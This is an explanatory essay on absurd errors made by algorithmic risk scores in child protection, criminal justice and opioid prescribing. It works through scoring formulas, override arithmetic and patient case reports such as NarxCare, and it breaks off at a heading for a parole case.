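# Absurd errors in algorithmic risk assessment that human decision makers would not make

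## Risk scores and what makes an error absurd

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a statistical formula to turn a person's records into a risk score, a number that ranks or estimates the chance of a bad outcome such as reoffending or a child's removal from home. Courts, probation services, child protection agencies, clinics and benefit offices all use such scores. Suppose a child protection hotline takes a call about a newborn, and the screen shows a risk of 9 out of 10. The only alarming entry in the file is a 1998 assault conviction under the name of the father, who was born in 1994. A database has linked his record to that of an older man with the same name. Any caseworker who read the two dates would know the score was wrong and reject it, without waiting to see what happened to the child.

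### From records to a number

*What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, divides the work into four steps: staff collect information, calculate a score, classify the person into a risk band, and customise the agency's response. In its made-up example, a person can get up to 2 points each for age at sentencing, any earlier commitment as a juvenile, current employment, and support from family or friends. A total of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is moderate, and 6 to 8 is high. If 60% of the people who scored 6 in the study that validated the scale reoffended, a new person who scores 6 has an estimated 60% chance of reoffending.

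American courts use a points scale, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), to help decide whom to release before trial. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the scale uses nine factors covering age, current charges and court history. Four factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, and seven produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. Five determine whether a "violence flag" appears. Each local system writes its own matrix linking scores to release conditions, and the judge may depart from it.

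Where a points scale adds whole numbers, a regression adds weighted ones. Logistic regression, a standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

in which p is the estimated chance of the outcome, each x is an item from the records (the number of prior convictions, say) and each b is a weight. Developers fit the weights to old cases, choosing the values that bring the estimates as close as possible to what happened to those people. The arithmetic also gives an idea of how far one wrong item can travel. Take an invented weight of 0.7 per conviction. Three convictions that belong to somebody else add 2.1 to the right-hand side, which multiplies the odds by about eight. A man whose own record would give him 10% gets 48%, with every other input correct.

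Most deployed tools seem to be of these simple kinds. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms...* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 publications on American child welfare and found that 56% used generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and 26% used supervised machine learning, in which software learns patterns from labelled past cases. That count is six years old, and nearly half of the publications described systems that were only proposals. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the Offender Assessment System (OASys), used in England and Wales since 2002, as a weighted scoring framework with no AI in it, due for replacement during 2026. According to *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, a 2025 report by the campaign group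 Statewatch, the basic OASys calculator gives a percentage chance of any proven reoffending within one and two years, and the predictors of general and violent reoffending use that result as an input. A single wrongly entered conviction can therefore affect several scores.

Some tools in daily use are machine learning models. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) uses one to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. The official record, HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, lists eight inputs: age and seven measures of time in custody and past assaults there. An estimate of 2 means that prisoners with a similar age and history averaged two incidents. Staff see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past behaviour. If the prisoner is new to custody or has a serious assault on record, staff also see a warning that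 the estimate may be less reliable.

The line between simple and complex is blurry. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some machine-learning models are simple enough to resemble handwritten rules. They also distinguish risk tools from software that people often confuse with them, which applies an agency's existing eligibility rules, as Indiana's welfare system did. Such software makes no predictions. It can still produce absurd results, but they come from a bad rule or a bad record.

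Finally, a person or a rule acts on the risk score. On a child protection hotline, the worker either screens the report in for investigation or screens it out, closing it without one.

### What counts as absurd

An absurd error is a score or label that a competent worker with the ordinary facts of the case would reject as plainly wrong, without needing to know how the future turns out. A score has to meet three conditions to qualify:

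1. The deciding fact was available at the time, whether in the file, on the call or in the room.
2. A competent worker would have used it.
3. The score contradicts it, so that no sensible weighing of the other facts could rescue the number.

The newborn's score meets all of them. The father's date of birth was on file, checking that a conviction belongs to the right man is routine, and without the conviction the family's score would be far below 9.

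Most disputes will be about the second condition. Suppose a grandmother has just moved in with a family that has a high score. If one experienced worker thinks her presence settles the matter and another thinks it changes little, the score is debatable and hard to call absurd. The test also concerns what a competent worker would do if they knew the relevant fact. Whether real workers with forty other open cases look for that fact is an empirical question, and a score that is absurd by this test can go unnoticed for years.

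One reason to compare a formula with a caseworker is that they adapt to unfamiliar cases at different times, according to *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019). A police officer or teacher who meets a new kind of case can rethink how the rule applies before deciding. An algorithm applies a boundary fixed during training, which changes only after the decision, and only if somebody sends a correction. This leads to what Alkhatib and Bernstein call "nonsensical decisions" in unusual cases, including those with broken-leg cues, which are rare, decisive facts that a person can see but the formula does not contain.

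Absurd errors are easy to confuse with mispredictions, which are reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's example, 40 of every 100 people who score 6 will not reoffend, though the scale has worked as designed for all of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where the truth exists now and a person could in principle know it, from prognostic tasks, which concern what will happen. Risk scoring is prognostic, and people are not very good at it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. But a risk score can depend on the answer to a diagnostic question, such as whether a 1998 conviction belongs to this father. A caseworker who forecasts worse than the formula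 could still catch its absurd errors, but much of the argument about human oversight does not distinguish between these two abilities.

Bias is a separate problem, because a biased score can still be plausible. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the people who live there collect more arrests, and a model trained on arrests will tend to score them higher. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that the higher scores can then bring more surveillance and more recorded offences. Each score may look sensible alongside the person's file, and the unfairness shows up only when someone compares groups.

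A correct score can also do harm if it is used to make a bad decision. HMPPS lists "model misapplication", the use of a model for tasks outside its design, among the main risks of its violence estimator. An example would be using an estimate of fights in prison to predict behaviour after release. Even the intended use can do harm. Wang and colleagues note that setting a higher bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can itself make reoffending more likely.

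### The vocabulary of error

A false positive is a high score that is not followed by the bad outcome, such as when a defendant with a high score for missing court shows up. A false negative is a low score for someone who does have the bad outcome, such as a child who later comes to harm. Both terms depend on the outcome, so neither is a good measure of absurdity. The newborn's score would still be absurd even if the father turned out, by coincidence, to be violent.

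Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a tool gives 1,000 people a 60% risk and about 600 of them reoffend, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated tool can still make absurd errors. If five of the 1,000 were scored on a stranger's record when their own would put them at 10%, the expected rate would fall only from 60% to 59.75%, and no calibration check would pick that up. A tool can also be poorly calibrated without making absurd errors. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the PSA, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so its thresholds led to too much detention. A judge there could read many files without seeing a score that looked absurd.

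Developers often cannot observe the harm that people care about, so they train the model to predict a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for that harm. The tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts foster placement or repeat referrals instead of maltreatment. Wang and colleagues also discuss a commercial program that looks for high-risk patients by predicting health costs instead of medical need. A seriously ill patient who has never been able to get treatment has cost little, so the program gives them a low score. That score may be an accurate forecast of spending, but it meets the test for an absurd error when it is labeled "medical risk", because a doctor who had examined the patient would reject it at once.

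An override is a decision against the tool's score or recommendation, as when a judge detains a defendant whom the matrix would release, and it may be an improvement or a mistake. Automation bias is following a tool's output despite available information that it is wrong, and it takes two forms. An omission error is a failure to act because the tool raised no alarm, as when a hotline worker hears a parent slurring on the line, sees a score of 2 and screens the report out. A commission error is an action taken because of a false alarm, such as sending investigators to the newborn's home over the 1998 conviction. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

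Algorithm aversion is relying on a tool less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who excuses his own wrong turn but stops trusting the GPS after it makes the same mistake. In their experiments, people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether to tie a cash bonus to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model perform, mistakes included, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

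*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, places automation bias and algorithm aversion at opposite ends of one spectrum and calls automation bias the more dangerous in many cases. Aversion still matters a good deal for absurd errors, because one ridiculous score may lead a worker to distrust the sound scores that follow. Aversion also makes a count of overrides nearly useless as evidence of vigilance, since a worker who distrusts the tool will reject good and bad scores alike. Evidence that people detect errors has to show that they override more often when the score is wrong.

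### Two questions for the evidence

People can correct an individual case without discovering that the tool is faulty. The caseworker who rejects the newborn's score may close the report and take the next call, leaving the false match in the database for whoever deals with the family next. A fault can also be serious without producing a single absurd score. Suppose a database query wrongly returns zero for a family's earlier referrals. The shown score, which appears on the worker's screen, is 5, while the assessed score, which the model should have produced from correct inputs, is 7. A worker who knows the family may well investigate anyway and, because 5 is believable, never suspect the software.

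Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, similarly distinguishes a person's judgement in a specific decision from institutional oversight, in which an agency must publicly justify a tool before adopting it. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that they rely on individual judgement, which most research finds unreliable. Even if Green is too pessimistic about individual workers, their success in single cases would not show that the agency had learned anything about its tool.

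The available kinds of evidence bear on these questions unequally:

- Reports from people who were on the receiving end of a score can prove that an absurd error happened, and often how. They cannot give a rate, and they favour people who found a lawyer or a journalist.
- Inspections and official reviews can open the records and the code, so they bear mainly on discovery. They depend on what agencies disclose. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that technical faults in such tools are not uncommon and that openness about them is, which suggests that the known faults are a minimum.
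- Deliberate tests feed a model altered or impossible records. They reveal what it will output, and nothing about whether a worker would have acted on it.
- A natural experiment arises when a fault sends wrong scores to real workers. Nobody could ethically set up such a trial in child abuse cases, so these accidents are valuable, but researchers can only look back at them and cannot vary the conditions to find out why people behaved as they did.
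- Observation of caseworkers brings out their reasons for following or ignoring a score, usually in a small number of offices.
- In a laboratory experiment the researcher knows which scores are wrong and can change one thing at a time. People may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation, however.
- Outcome data can show whether overrides improved on the scores, with one awkward gap: when a judge detains a defendant, nobody ever learns whether that person would have come to court.

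## Why a formula can miss what a caseworker sees

A risk formula uses a fixed list of items, so a fact outside the list cannot change the score. Other errors arise when software enters wrong data, when training gives a fact no weight or a misleading one, or when an agency treats the score as a prediction of something the formula wasn't built to predict. A caseworker can often spot these errors. But caseworkers also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions, so their corrections help on balance only if they are right often enough.

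### A fact with no term

Take an invented tool that estimates the chance of a new arrest for assault or robbery within two years. Its formula starts at −2.0, adds 1.5 for a long criminal record and adds 0.8 for an early first arrest. A man with both has log-odds of

−2.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3

which gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%. Last winter a car crash left him paralysed from the neck down. The formula has no term for paralysis, so his risk stays at 57%, and his probation officer could add any number of medical letters to the file without moving it. To bring the risk down to 2%, the formula would need a paralysis term with a weight of about −4.2, much larger than either of the other two.

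Even careful developers can only use facts that the agency records in a consistent form, and a probation database is more likely to have a field for convictions than for spinal injuries. If they added a field for spinal injuries, the deciding fact in the next case would be something else, such as a coma or a deportation. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 categories, and that working out a table for every combination is not worth the effort.

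How much a missing fact matters also depends on what the tool predicts. If the outcome were any new arrest, including for fraud or threats, paralysis would lower the risk less, and 57% would look high but not absurd.

### Wrong entries

A formula can include the right term but have the wrong value for it. A stranger's conviction raised the newborn's score, but a wrong value can also lower a score. If a database search fails and the software stores the failure as a zero, the paralysed man's long record and early arrest both drop out of the formula, which leaves −2.0 and a risk of 12%.

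Something like this happened in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues report that live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some counts and yes-or-no items. They also describe a milder mismatch that arises as cases develop. The adult listed as the perpetrator at the time of the call may not be the one listed later, and a score reflects whatever the file contained when the software ran. A worker who hears halfway through the call that the stepfather moved out in March can take that into account at once.

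### Facts too rare to earn a weight

Suppose the developers do add a field for paralysis. Their training data hold 10,000 past cases, including three paralysed people, none of whom had a new arrest. An ordinary logistic regression would keep lowering the weight for paralysis without limit, because each decrease fits those three people slightly better. That happens to be roughly right for paralysis. But if 20% of people in the data had a new arrest, any three people picked at random have a 51% chance of all avoiding one (0.8³). About half of the irrelevant traits shared by exactly three people would therefore also seem to rule out a new arrest.

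One common safeguard is the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for every weight. It minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, where λ is a number that sets how strict the penalty is. An item gets a weight only if it improves the fit by enough to justify the penalty. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out what this does to yes-or-no items in linear regression. In the simplest case, where the items are uncorrelated and unscaled and there is no random noise, each item has a signal of

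z = β × n × q(1 − q)

Here β is the item's true effect, n is the number of cases and q is the share of cases that have the item. The lasso shrinks the signal towards zero by λ, a step known as soft-thresholding:

S(z) = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

It then divides the result by n × q(1 − q) to get the weight. Any item whose signal is smaller than λ gets a weight of exactly zero.

Paralysis lowers the risk from 57% to almost zero, so β is about −0.57. With three cases in 10,000, the size of its signal is 0.57 × 10,000 × 0.0003 × 0.9997, or about 1.7. A weak item that 30% of people have, and that raises the risk by only five percentage points, has a signal of 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 105. If λ is 50, the weak item keeps a weight of about 0.026, roughly half its true effect, but paralysis drops out of the formula, as it would at any λ above 1.7.

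Many developers first scale each item by dividing it by its standard deviation, which reduces the weak item's advantage from about 60 to 1 to little more than 2 to 1. Dividing by the variance instead removes the disadvantage of rare items, but Larsson and Wallin show that it also makes their estimated weights much more erratic. With three cases, one unexpected arrest could change the weight completely. In one of their simulations, with 500 cases and no scaling, an item with a real effect consistently got a weight of zero when 99% of the cases had the same value for it.

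A caseworker knows, as everyone does, that a man who cannot move his arms is not going to punch anyone. That knowledge comes from everyday experience rather than from training data such as probation records.

### Danger that past help has hidden

Some dangerous situations are common in the records and still look safe there, because agencies responded to them well. Imagine a county where workers investigate 95% of calls about a parent who overdosed while alone with a baby. Without an investigation, 60% of these families would be back on the hotline within six months. With an investigation and treatment, 10% are. The rate in the county's records is

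0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%

Calls about dirty homes worry the workers less, and they investigate only 20% of them. The return rate is 20% without an investigation and 15% with one, so the recorded rate is 19%. A model trained on these records would rank the dirty home above the overdose. That ranking is accurate about the past, but the worker taking the call needs to know the risk if they screen it out, which is 60% for the overdose and 20% for the dirty home. In a well-known medical example, a pneumonia model gave asthma patients a lower risk of death, apparently because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

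Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, measured the effect using more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that workers had screened out, where no investigation could have lowered the risk. Both models predicted whether the family would be referred again within six months. The researchers then tested the models on cases where social workers had later removed a child from home, assuming that these were the most dangerous. If each model had picked half of all calls for investigation, about the county's actual rate, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly 50% of the removal cases, compared with 27% for the other model. The first model was also slightly worse than chance at ranking cases by the likelihood of removal (0.48 on a scale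 where 0.5 is chance), while the second scored 0.62.

The usual test, which compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, would not have exposed this, and an agency that relied on it would have picked the worse model. The records include all the families that the county's services had helped, so the first model looked well calibrated and the second seemed to overestimate risk.

The comparison has two weak points. First, social workers make the removal decisions, so a model that agrees with them will do well whether or not they were right. Second, training on screened-out calls works only if the data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome, which nobody can check. Suppose workers tend to investigate when the caller sounds frightened, and the tool has no field for that. The screened-out calls will then be the calmer ones, and a model that learns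 from them will still put the risk too low. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) shows mathematically that models with this kind of gap underestimate risk in a standard risk assessment setting. In its tests, the errors were extremely large for the people at highest risk, and its corrected models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong event

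Even if no past intervention had distorted the records, the event that a model predicts may differ from the harm that caseworkers want to prevent. Some models predict new referrals, which happen only when somebody makes a report. If a feuding neighbour has reported a family eleven times and investigators have found nothing each time, a twelfth report is close to certain, so the model should give the family a very high score. A neglected toddler in a farmhouse that almost nobody visits should get a low score, because few people could report the neglect. Both forecasts may be correct, but a caseworker who had read the eleven reports and heard from the one visitor who had been inside the farmhouse would judge the toddler to be at greater risk.

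Foster placement is a flawed proxy for a different reason. Coston and colleagues note that it can be observed only for families under investigation. If developers count every other child as "not placed", a child whom workers wrongly screened out is recorded as safe in the training data.

### One score for a whole household

In Allegheny County, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, one model estimates each child's chance of placement and another estimates the chance of a new referral. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. A call about a family with four children therefore produces eight scores, any of which could be the one shown.

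This makes false alarms more likely. If each of the eight scores had an independent 2% chance of an error large enough to top the rest, about 15% of four-child families would get an inflated number (1 − 0.98⁸). The real figure would probably be lower for the same error rate, because one parent's record can affect all eight scores, so errors would tend to occur together. An error that makes a score too low often makes no difference, because a sibling's higher score is used instead.

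The rule makes sense for an agency that is mainly afraid of missing a child in danger, but it can produce strange results. A 16-year-old's history of foster care could produce a score of 19 for a call about a toddler's missed dental appointment, and the score alone does not show whose history it reflects.

### Meehl's broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl discussed facts that a formula leaves out. As Grove and Meehl retell his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days earlier and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to keep relying on the equation.

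Meehl took this objection to formulas seriously, although he generally favoured them. Each such fact is rare, but there may be many different ones. If 200 such facts each applied to one person in 10,000, about 2% of people would have at least one, and an agency that handles 50,000 cases a year would see about 1,000 of these people.

Meehl also replied to the objection, first with Robyn Dawes and David Faust and later with Grove. They argued that people see too many broken legs. Grove and Meehl divide all cases into those where the clinician agrees with the formula and those where the clinician goes against it. When the two agree, they are right equally often, so if clinicians were usually right when they went against the formula, they would be more accurate overall. But in a review of 136 studies (the ones behind the 10% average advantage for algorithms), the formula was clearly better in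 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were better in 8. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies.

According to Grove and Meehl, the broken leg is a special case because it involves two near-certainties. Anyone can confirm that the professor is in a cast, and everyone agrees on how a hip cast affects movement. A parole board that goes against a formula because a prisoner seems to have matured lacks both kinds of certainty. The board may have misread the prisoner, and nobody knows how strongly apparent maturity predicts staying out of trouble.

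Many absurd errors would pass this strict test. The newborn's score would, because anyone can check the father's date of birth and nobody thinks a four-year-old can have a conviction for assault. The grandmother who has just moved in is more like the prisoner who seems to have matured.

### When overrides help

The argument can be made exact for a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose workers override the tool in a share r of all cases, and a share p of those overrides is right. With only two options, the tool was wrong whenever the override is right, and right whenever the override is wrong. In the overridden cases the workers' accuracy is therefore p and the tool's would have been 1 − p. The change in overall accuracy is

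r × [p − (1 − p)] = r(2p − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are right and reduce it if fewer than half are. Suppose caseworkers override 100 of 1,000 decisions and are right 40 times. They correct 40 mistakes but turn 60 correct decisions into wrong ones, a net loss of 20 correct decisions, or two percentage points of accuracy.

These workers may still be quite good at spotting errors. If the tool is right 80% of the time, someone who overrode it in 100 random cases would be right in only 20 of them. The workers are right in 40, but they still make the decisions worse overall because they are wrong in the other 60. Workers have to be more selective about overriding a tool when it is more accurate.

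This also exposes a gap in the broken-leg reply. Grove and Meehl first say it follows necessarily that clinicians' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong, but a few paragraphs later they concede that this is too quick. In many disagreements, perhaps most, the clinician has no special fact and has only weighed the same items differently, and less consistently. Errors in these cases could outweigh the gains from sound overrides. Suppose 20 of the 100 overrides rest on a plain fact such as a mistaken identity, and 19 of those are right. The other 80 are ordinary differences of opinion, and 21 of those are right. The total is still 40 right and 60 wrong, a net loss of 20. Banning all overrides would remove the loss, but keeping only the 20 based on a plain fact would produce a net gain of 18.

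Grove and Meehl recommend that, if research supports the approach, clinicians should learn that the formula usually outperforms them and should set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether overriding the formula in clear-cut cases helps. Researchers have since measured real overrides, though it is often hard to tell from the data why someone made them.

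Equal costs are a poor assumption in child protection, where missing a child in danger is usually much worse than a needless investigation. Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F. When a worker screens in a call that the tool rated low, a correct override saves M and a mistaken one costs F. On average this is worth doing if pM > (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (M + F)

When a worker screens out a call that the tool rated high, M and F switch places, so p has to be above M / (M + F).

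If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a worker who overrides the score needs to be right only 10% of the time when screening in, but 90% of the time when screening out. If the earlier 100 overrides, 40 of them right, were all screen-ins, they would prevent 40 misses and add 60 needless investigations, a net gain equivalent to preventing 300 false alarms. If they were all screen-outs, they would prevent 40 needless investigations and add 60 misses, a net loss equivalent to adding 500 false alarms. This is a good reason to make it harder to override the score to screen a call out than to screen one in. Allegheny County does so by requiring a supervisor's approval before a worker can screen out a call with one of the highest placement scores. The ratio of nine is invented, and the real one is a matter of judgement. Families who have been through a needless investigation may well consider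 a false alarm worse than the agency does.

### How human errors differ

People make gross errors too. A 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe compared psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with predictions from a 30-item rating scale. For the 139 patients who did not improve, 85% of the scale's predictions were correct, compared with 49% of the psychiatrists'. The psychiatrists' errors were wrong predictions, but people can also make absurd errors. At the end of a double shift, a worker may open the wrong sibling's file or mistake a conviction for a dismissed charge.

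Caseworkers' slips tend to be scattered. If each worker misreads 1% of files at random, and a second worker reads every file independently, both will misread only about one in 10,000. But running the same software twice gives the same wrong score twice. A query that returns zero by mistake will do so for every family whose record goes through it, in every office that uses the tool. The swapped formulas in OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, affected every score they produced.

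The contrast is not complete, because human errors are rarely independent. People in one office share their training and prejudices, and they may all disbelieve the same kind of mother. A second reader from that office won't help much. Shared prejudice can also be harder to correct than a software fault. Once somebody finds a bad query, the agency can fix it everywhere and recalculate the old scores, as long as it has kept the data. In Allegheny County, this let researchers compare the shown scores with the assessed ones. An agency has no similar way to work out what a tired worker would have decided on a better day.

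## Case reports from people who were scored

People usually discover a bad risk score through its consequences, such as a refused prescription or a cancelled hearing. They then have to trace the score to the record or rule behind it, often without access to the formula. Some of the people in the American cases below were able to trace their scores much further than others.

### A patient and her dogs

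In July 2020 a 32-year-old psychology student in Michigan went to hospital with severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) calls her Kathryn, her middle name. Doctors admitted her and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioning the high scores in her chart and "the prescriptions you're on". The hospital sent her home still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing "a report from the NarxCare database".

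NarxCare is software that summarises a patient's record in a state prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), a database of prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. Bamboo Health, a Kentucky company then called Appriss, makes the software. Most states require doctors and pharmacists to check the PDMP, and more than 20 use NarxCare. It displays three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and in some states an Overdose Risk Score. Each score runs from 000 to 999.

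Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. For the narcotic score, the software measures five things over four overlapping periods and converts each to a scale from 0 to 99, which roughly gives the patient's percentile in the state database. It averages the periods, then takes a weighted average in which opioid dose counts three times, overlapping prescriptions twice, and prescribers, pharmacies and sedative dose once each. In the company's example, a patient averages 84 for dose, 57 for overlaps, 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies and 0 for sedatives:

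(3 × 84 + 2 × 57 + 77 + 61 + 0) / 8 = 63

The last digit is the number of active prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

Kathryn saw one other doctor, a psychiatrist, and could not understand why her scores were high. Then she read other pain patients' accounts online and thought of her dogs' prescriptions. Bear and Moose were elderly rescues with serious medical problems, and their vets had prescribed opioids, barbiturates and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that dogs can need in very large doses. An example with invented numbers shows how those drugs could affect her score. Suppose her own prescriptions put her at 40 for dose, 40 for overlaps, 30 for prescribers, 20 for pharmacies and 40 for sedatives, for a weighted average of 36. If the dogs' drugs raise those figures to 60, 80, 70, 60 and 90, the average rises to 70,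 and a patient in the 360s moves into the top 1%.

The dogs' drugs were in her record because animals have no record of their own. The Michigan Administrative Code's *Electronic system for monitoring schedules 2, 3, 4, and 5 controlled substances* requires anyone who dispenses a controlled drug for an animal to report it with the owner's name, address, date of birth and identification number. Only a species code, 01 for a human and 02 for an animal, distinguishes the dog's prescriptions from the owner's. Wrong codes are "not uncommon", according to the Institute for Intergovernmental Research's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Veterinary Best Practices* (2020), a federally funded guide. It recommends checking each code against the prescriber's licence, which would catch a vet's prescription coded as human.

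Some states now exclude correctly coded animal prescriptions from the scores. North Carolina does, according to NCDHHS's *Reporting Gabapentin Dispensations FAQ for Animal Shelters, Animal Rescues, and Unowned Animals*. Minnesota does too, but the Minnesota PMP's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions* adds that these prescriptions still count towards the totals of prescribers, prescriptions and pharmacies in the report's summary. Both states also treat a shelter or rescue director, or an animal control officer, as the owner of an animal whose owner is unknown. The summary could therefore make the director of a busy Minnesota shelter seem to be collecting drugs on a large scale. A pharmacist would have to look at the individual prescriptions, where an animal icon marks each one, to see that they were for animals.

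Kathryn's explanation is plausible but unproven. WIRED did not report that anyone had recalculated her scores without the dogs' prescriptions, and the company told the magazine that pets' prescriptions only very rarely drive up a score. Kathryn was also taking an opioid and a benzodiazepine herself, a combination that raises the risk of overdose. If Michigan was already excluding animal prescriptions in 2020, the dogs' prescriptions could have raised her scores only if they were recorded under the wrong species code. The remark about her prescriptions suggests that hospital staff had looked beyond the scores, but a list that mixed her drugs with the dogs' would have seemed to confirm the scores.

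A year later she was still trying to clear her record, and her psychiatrist was the only doctor she had. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* refers people who find errors to the state's PDMP administrator. Patients can ask the state for their prescription data but cannot look at NarxCare themselves. The company says clinicians should never use the information as the sole justification for refusing medication.

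Clinicians do not always follow that advice. Elizabeth Amirault told KFF Health News, for *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, that a nurse practitioner in Indiana said to her in August 2022, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. Her account does not show that the score was wrong. She had had many operations and doctors, so the score may have summarised her prescriptions accurately and still been a poor reason to leave her in pain.

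### Counting treatment as danger

Ryan Ward's complaint about NarxCare is better supported, because the company's own document confirms part of the mechanism. Ward, who lives in Florida, had for years taken buprenorphine, an opioid that treats opioid addiction and cuts the death rate by half or more. According to WIRED, his usual pharmacy stopped stocking it in 2018, and six others turned him away. At the next one, he first showed the pharmacist his LinkedIn page and explained what had happened. She saw a very high Overdose Risk Score but filled the prescription anyway, since refusing it would have made an overdose more likely.

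The version of the Overdose Risk Score that Bamboo Health described in 2023 is a logistic regression with nine inputs. The total opioid dose over the past year, which includes buprenorphine, has the most weight, at 25–30%. If Ward had stopped his treatment, his score would have fallen over the following months while his risk of dying rose. The company warns clinicians that medicines like buprenorphine can have a "meaningful impact" on the score and tells them to check the prescriptions.

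Ward's high score may not have been absurd in itself, because people with a history of opioid addiction have a higher risk of overdose than most patients. But withholding the treatment in response made no sense. One of seven pharmacists recognised this, although the other six may have had additional reasons for refusing. Ward said the company ignored his attempts to contact it, and three years later other pharmacies were still turning him away.

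Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon who led the American Medical Association's task force on pain care, saw an elevated addiction risk score for a patient who needed opioids after an operation. He told The New York Times for *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024) that he reviewed the patient's history and found no cause for concern. He said it would be wrong for him to refuse pain relief because of any number above zero, though the article notes that many clinicians lack his knowledge and confidence.

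### What the validation figures mean

A doctor deciding whether to trust the Overdose Risk Score might look at its published precision, the share of flagged patients who really did die of an overdose. Bamboo Health trained the model on more than 5,000 overdose deaths and 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who had not died that way. It reports a precision of 75%. It also reports that the model flagged 57% of the people who died and correctly left 81% of the others unflagged. These three figures are consistent only if about half the people in the calculation had died. In the training data there were 100 survivors for every death, and the same error rates would give a precision of

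0.57 / (0.57 + 100 × 0.19) = 2.9%

The results from a second state are worse. The company reports that the score flagged 63% of the patients who died there and correctly did not flag only 41% of the others, with a precision of 52%. But the sample had about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients, which makes the precision 1.3%. Since 1.2% of the whole sample had died, a flag gave a doctor almost no information. Very high scores were more informative. The odds of death for patients who scored 600 or more were 4.4 times the odds for those below 200, though the corresponding ratios in the training data were 19 or higher.

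In the main independent test, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from the company's description, using California's PDMP and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions reached a precision of between 1% and 32%, far below the 75% in the company's test. Wang and colleagues suggest that undisclosed inputs, undocumented processing or a flaw in the company's test could explain the difference. By the same arithmetic, a test sample in which half the people had died would alone explain much of it. Their models also predicted other outcomes, such as starting treatment for addiction, so the comparison cannot show how often NarxCare itself is wrong.

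Bamboo Health now says the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose and only highlights similarities to people who did. That is hard to reconcile with its 2023 document, which describes the score as an indicator of the likelihood of such a death.

According to Awesome Capital's *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), a repost of a Medscape article, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a 2023 petition to recall NarxCare on the grounds that such petitions cannot be used to request enforcement. A patients' group, the Doctor Patient Forum, filed another petition in spring 2025, which drew more than 1,000 comments. According to Axios's *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the company behind NarxCare says federal law exempts the software from FDA regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations.

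### Calvin Alexander's parole hearing

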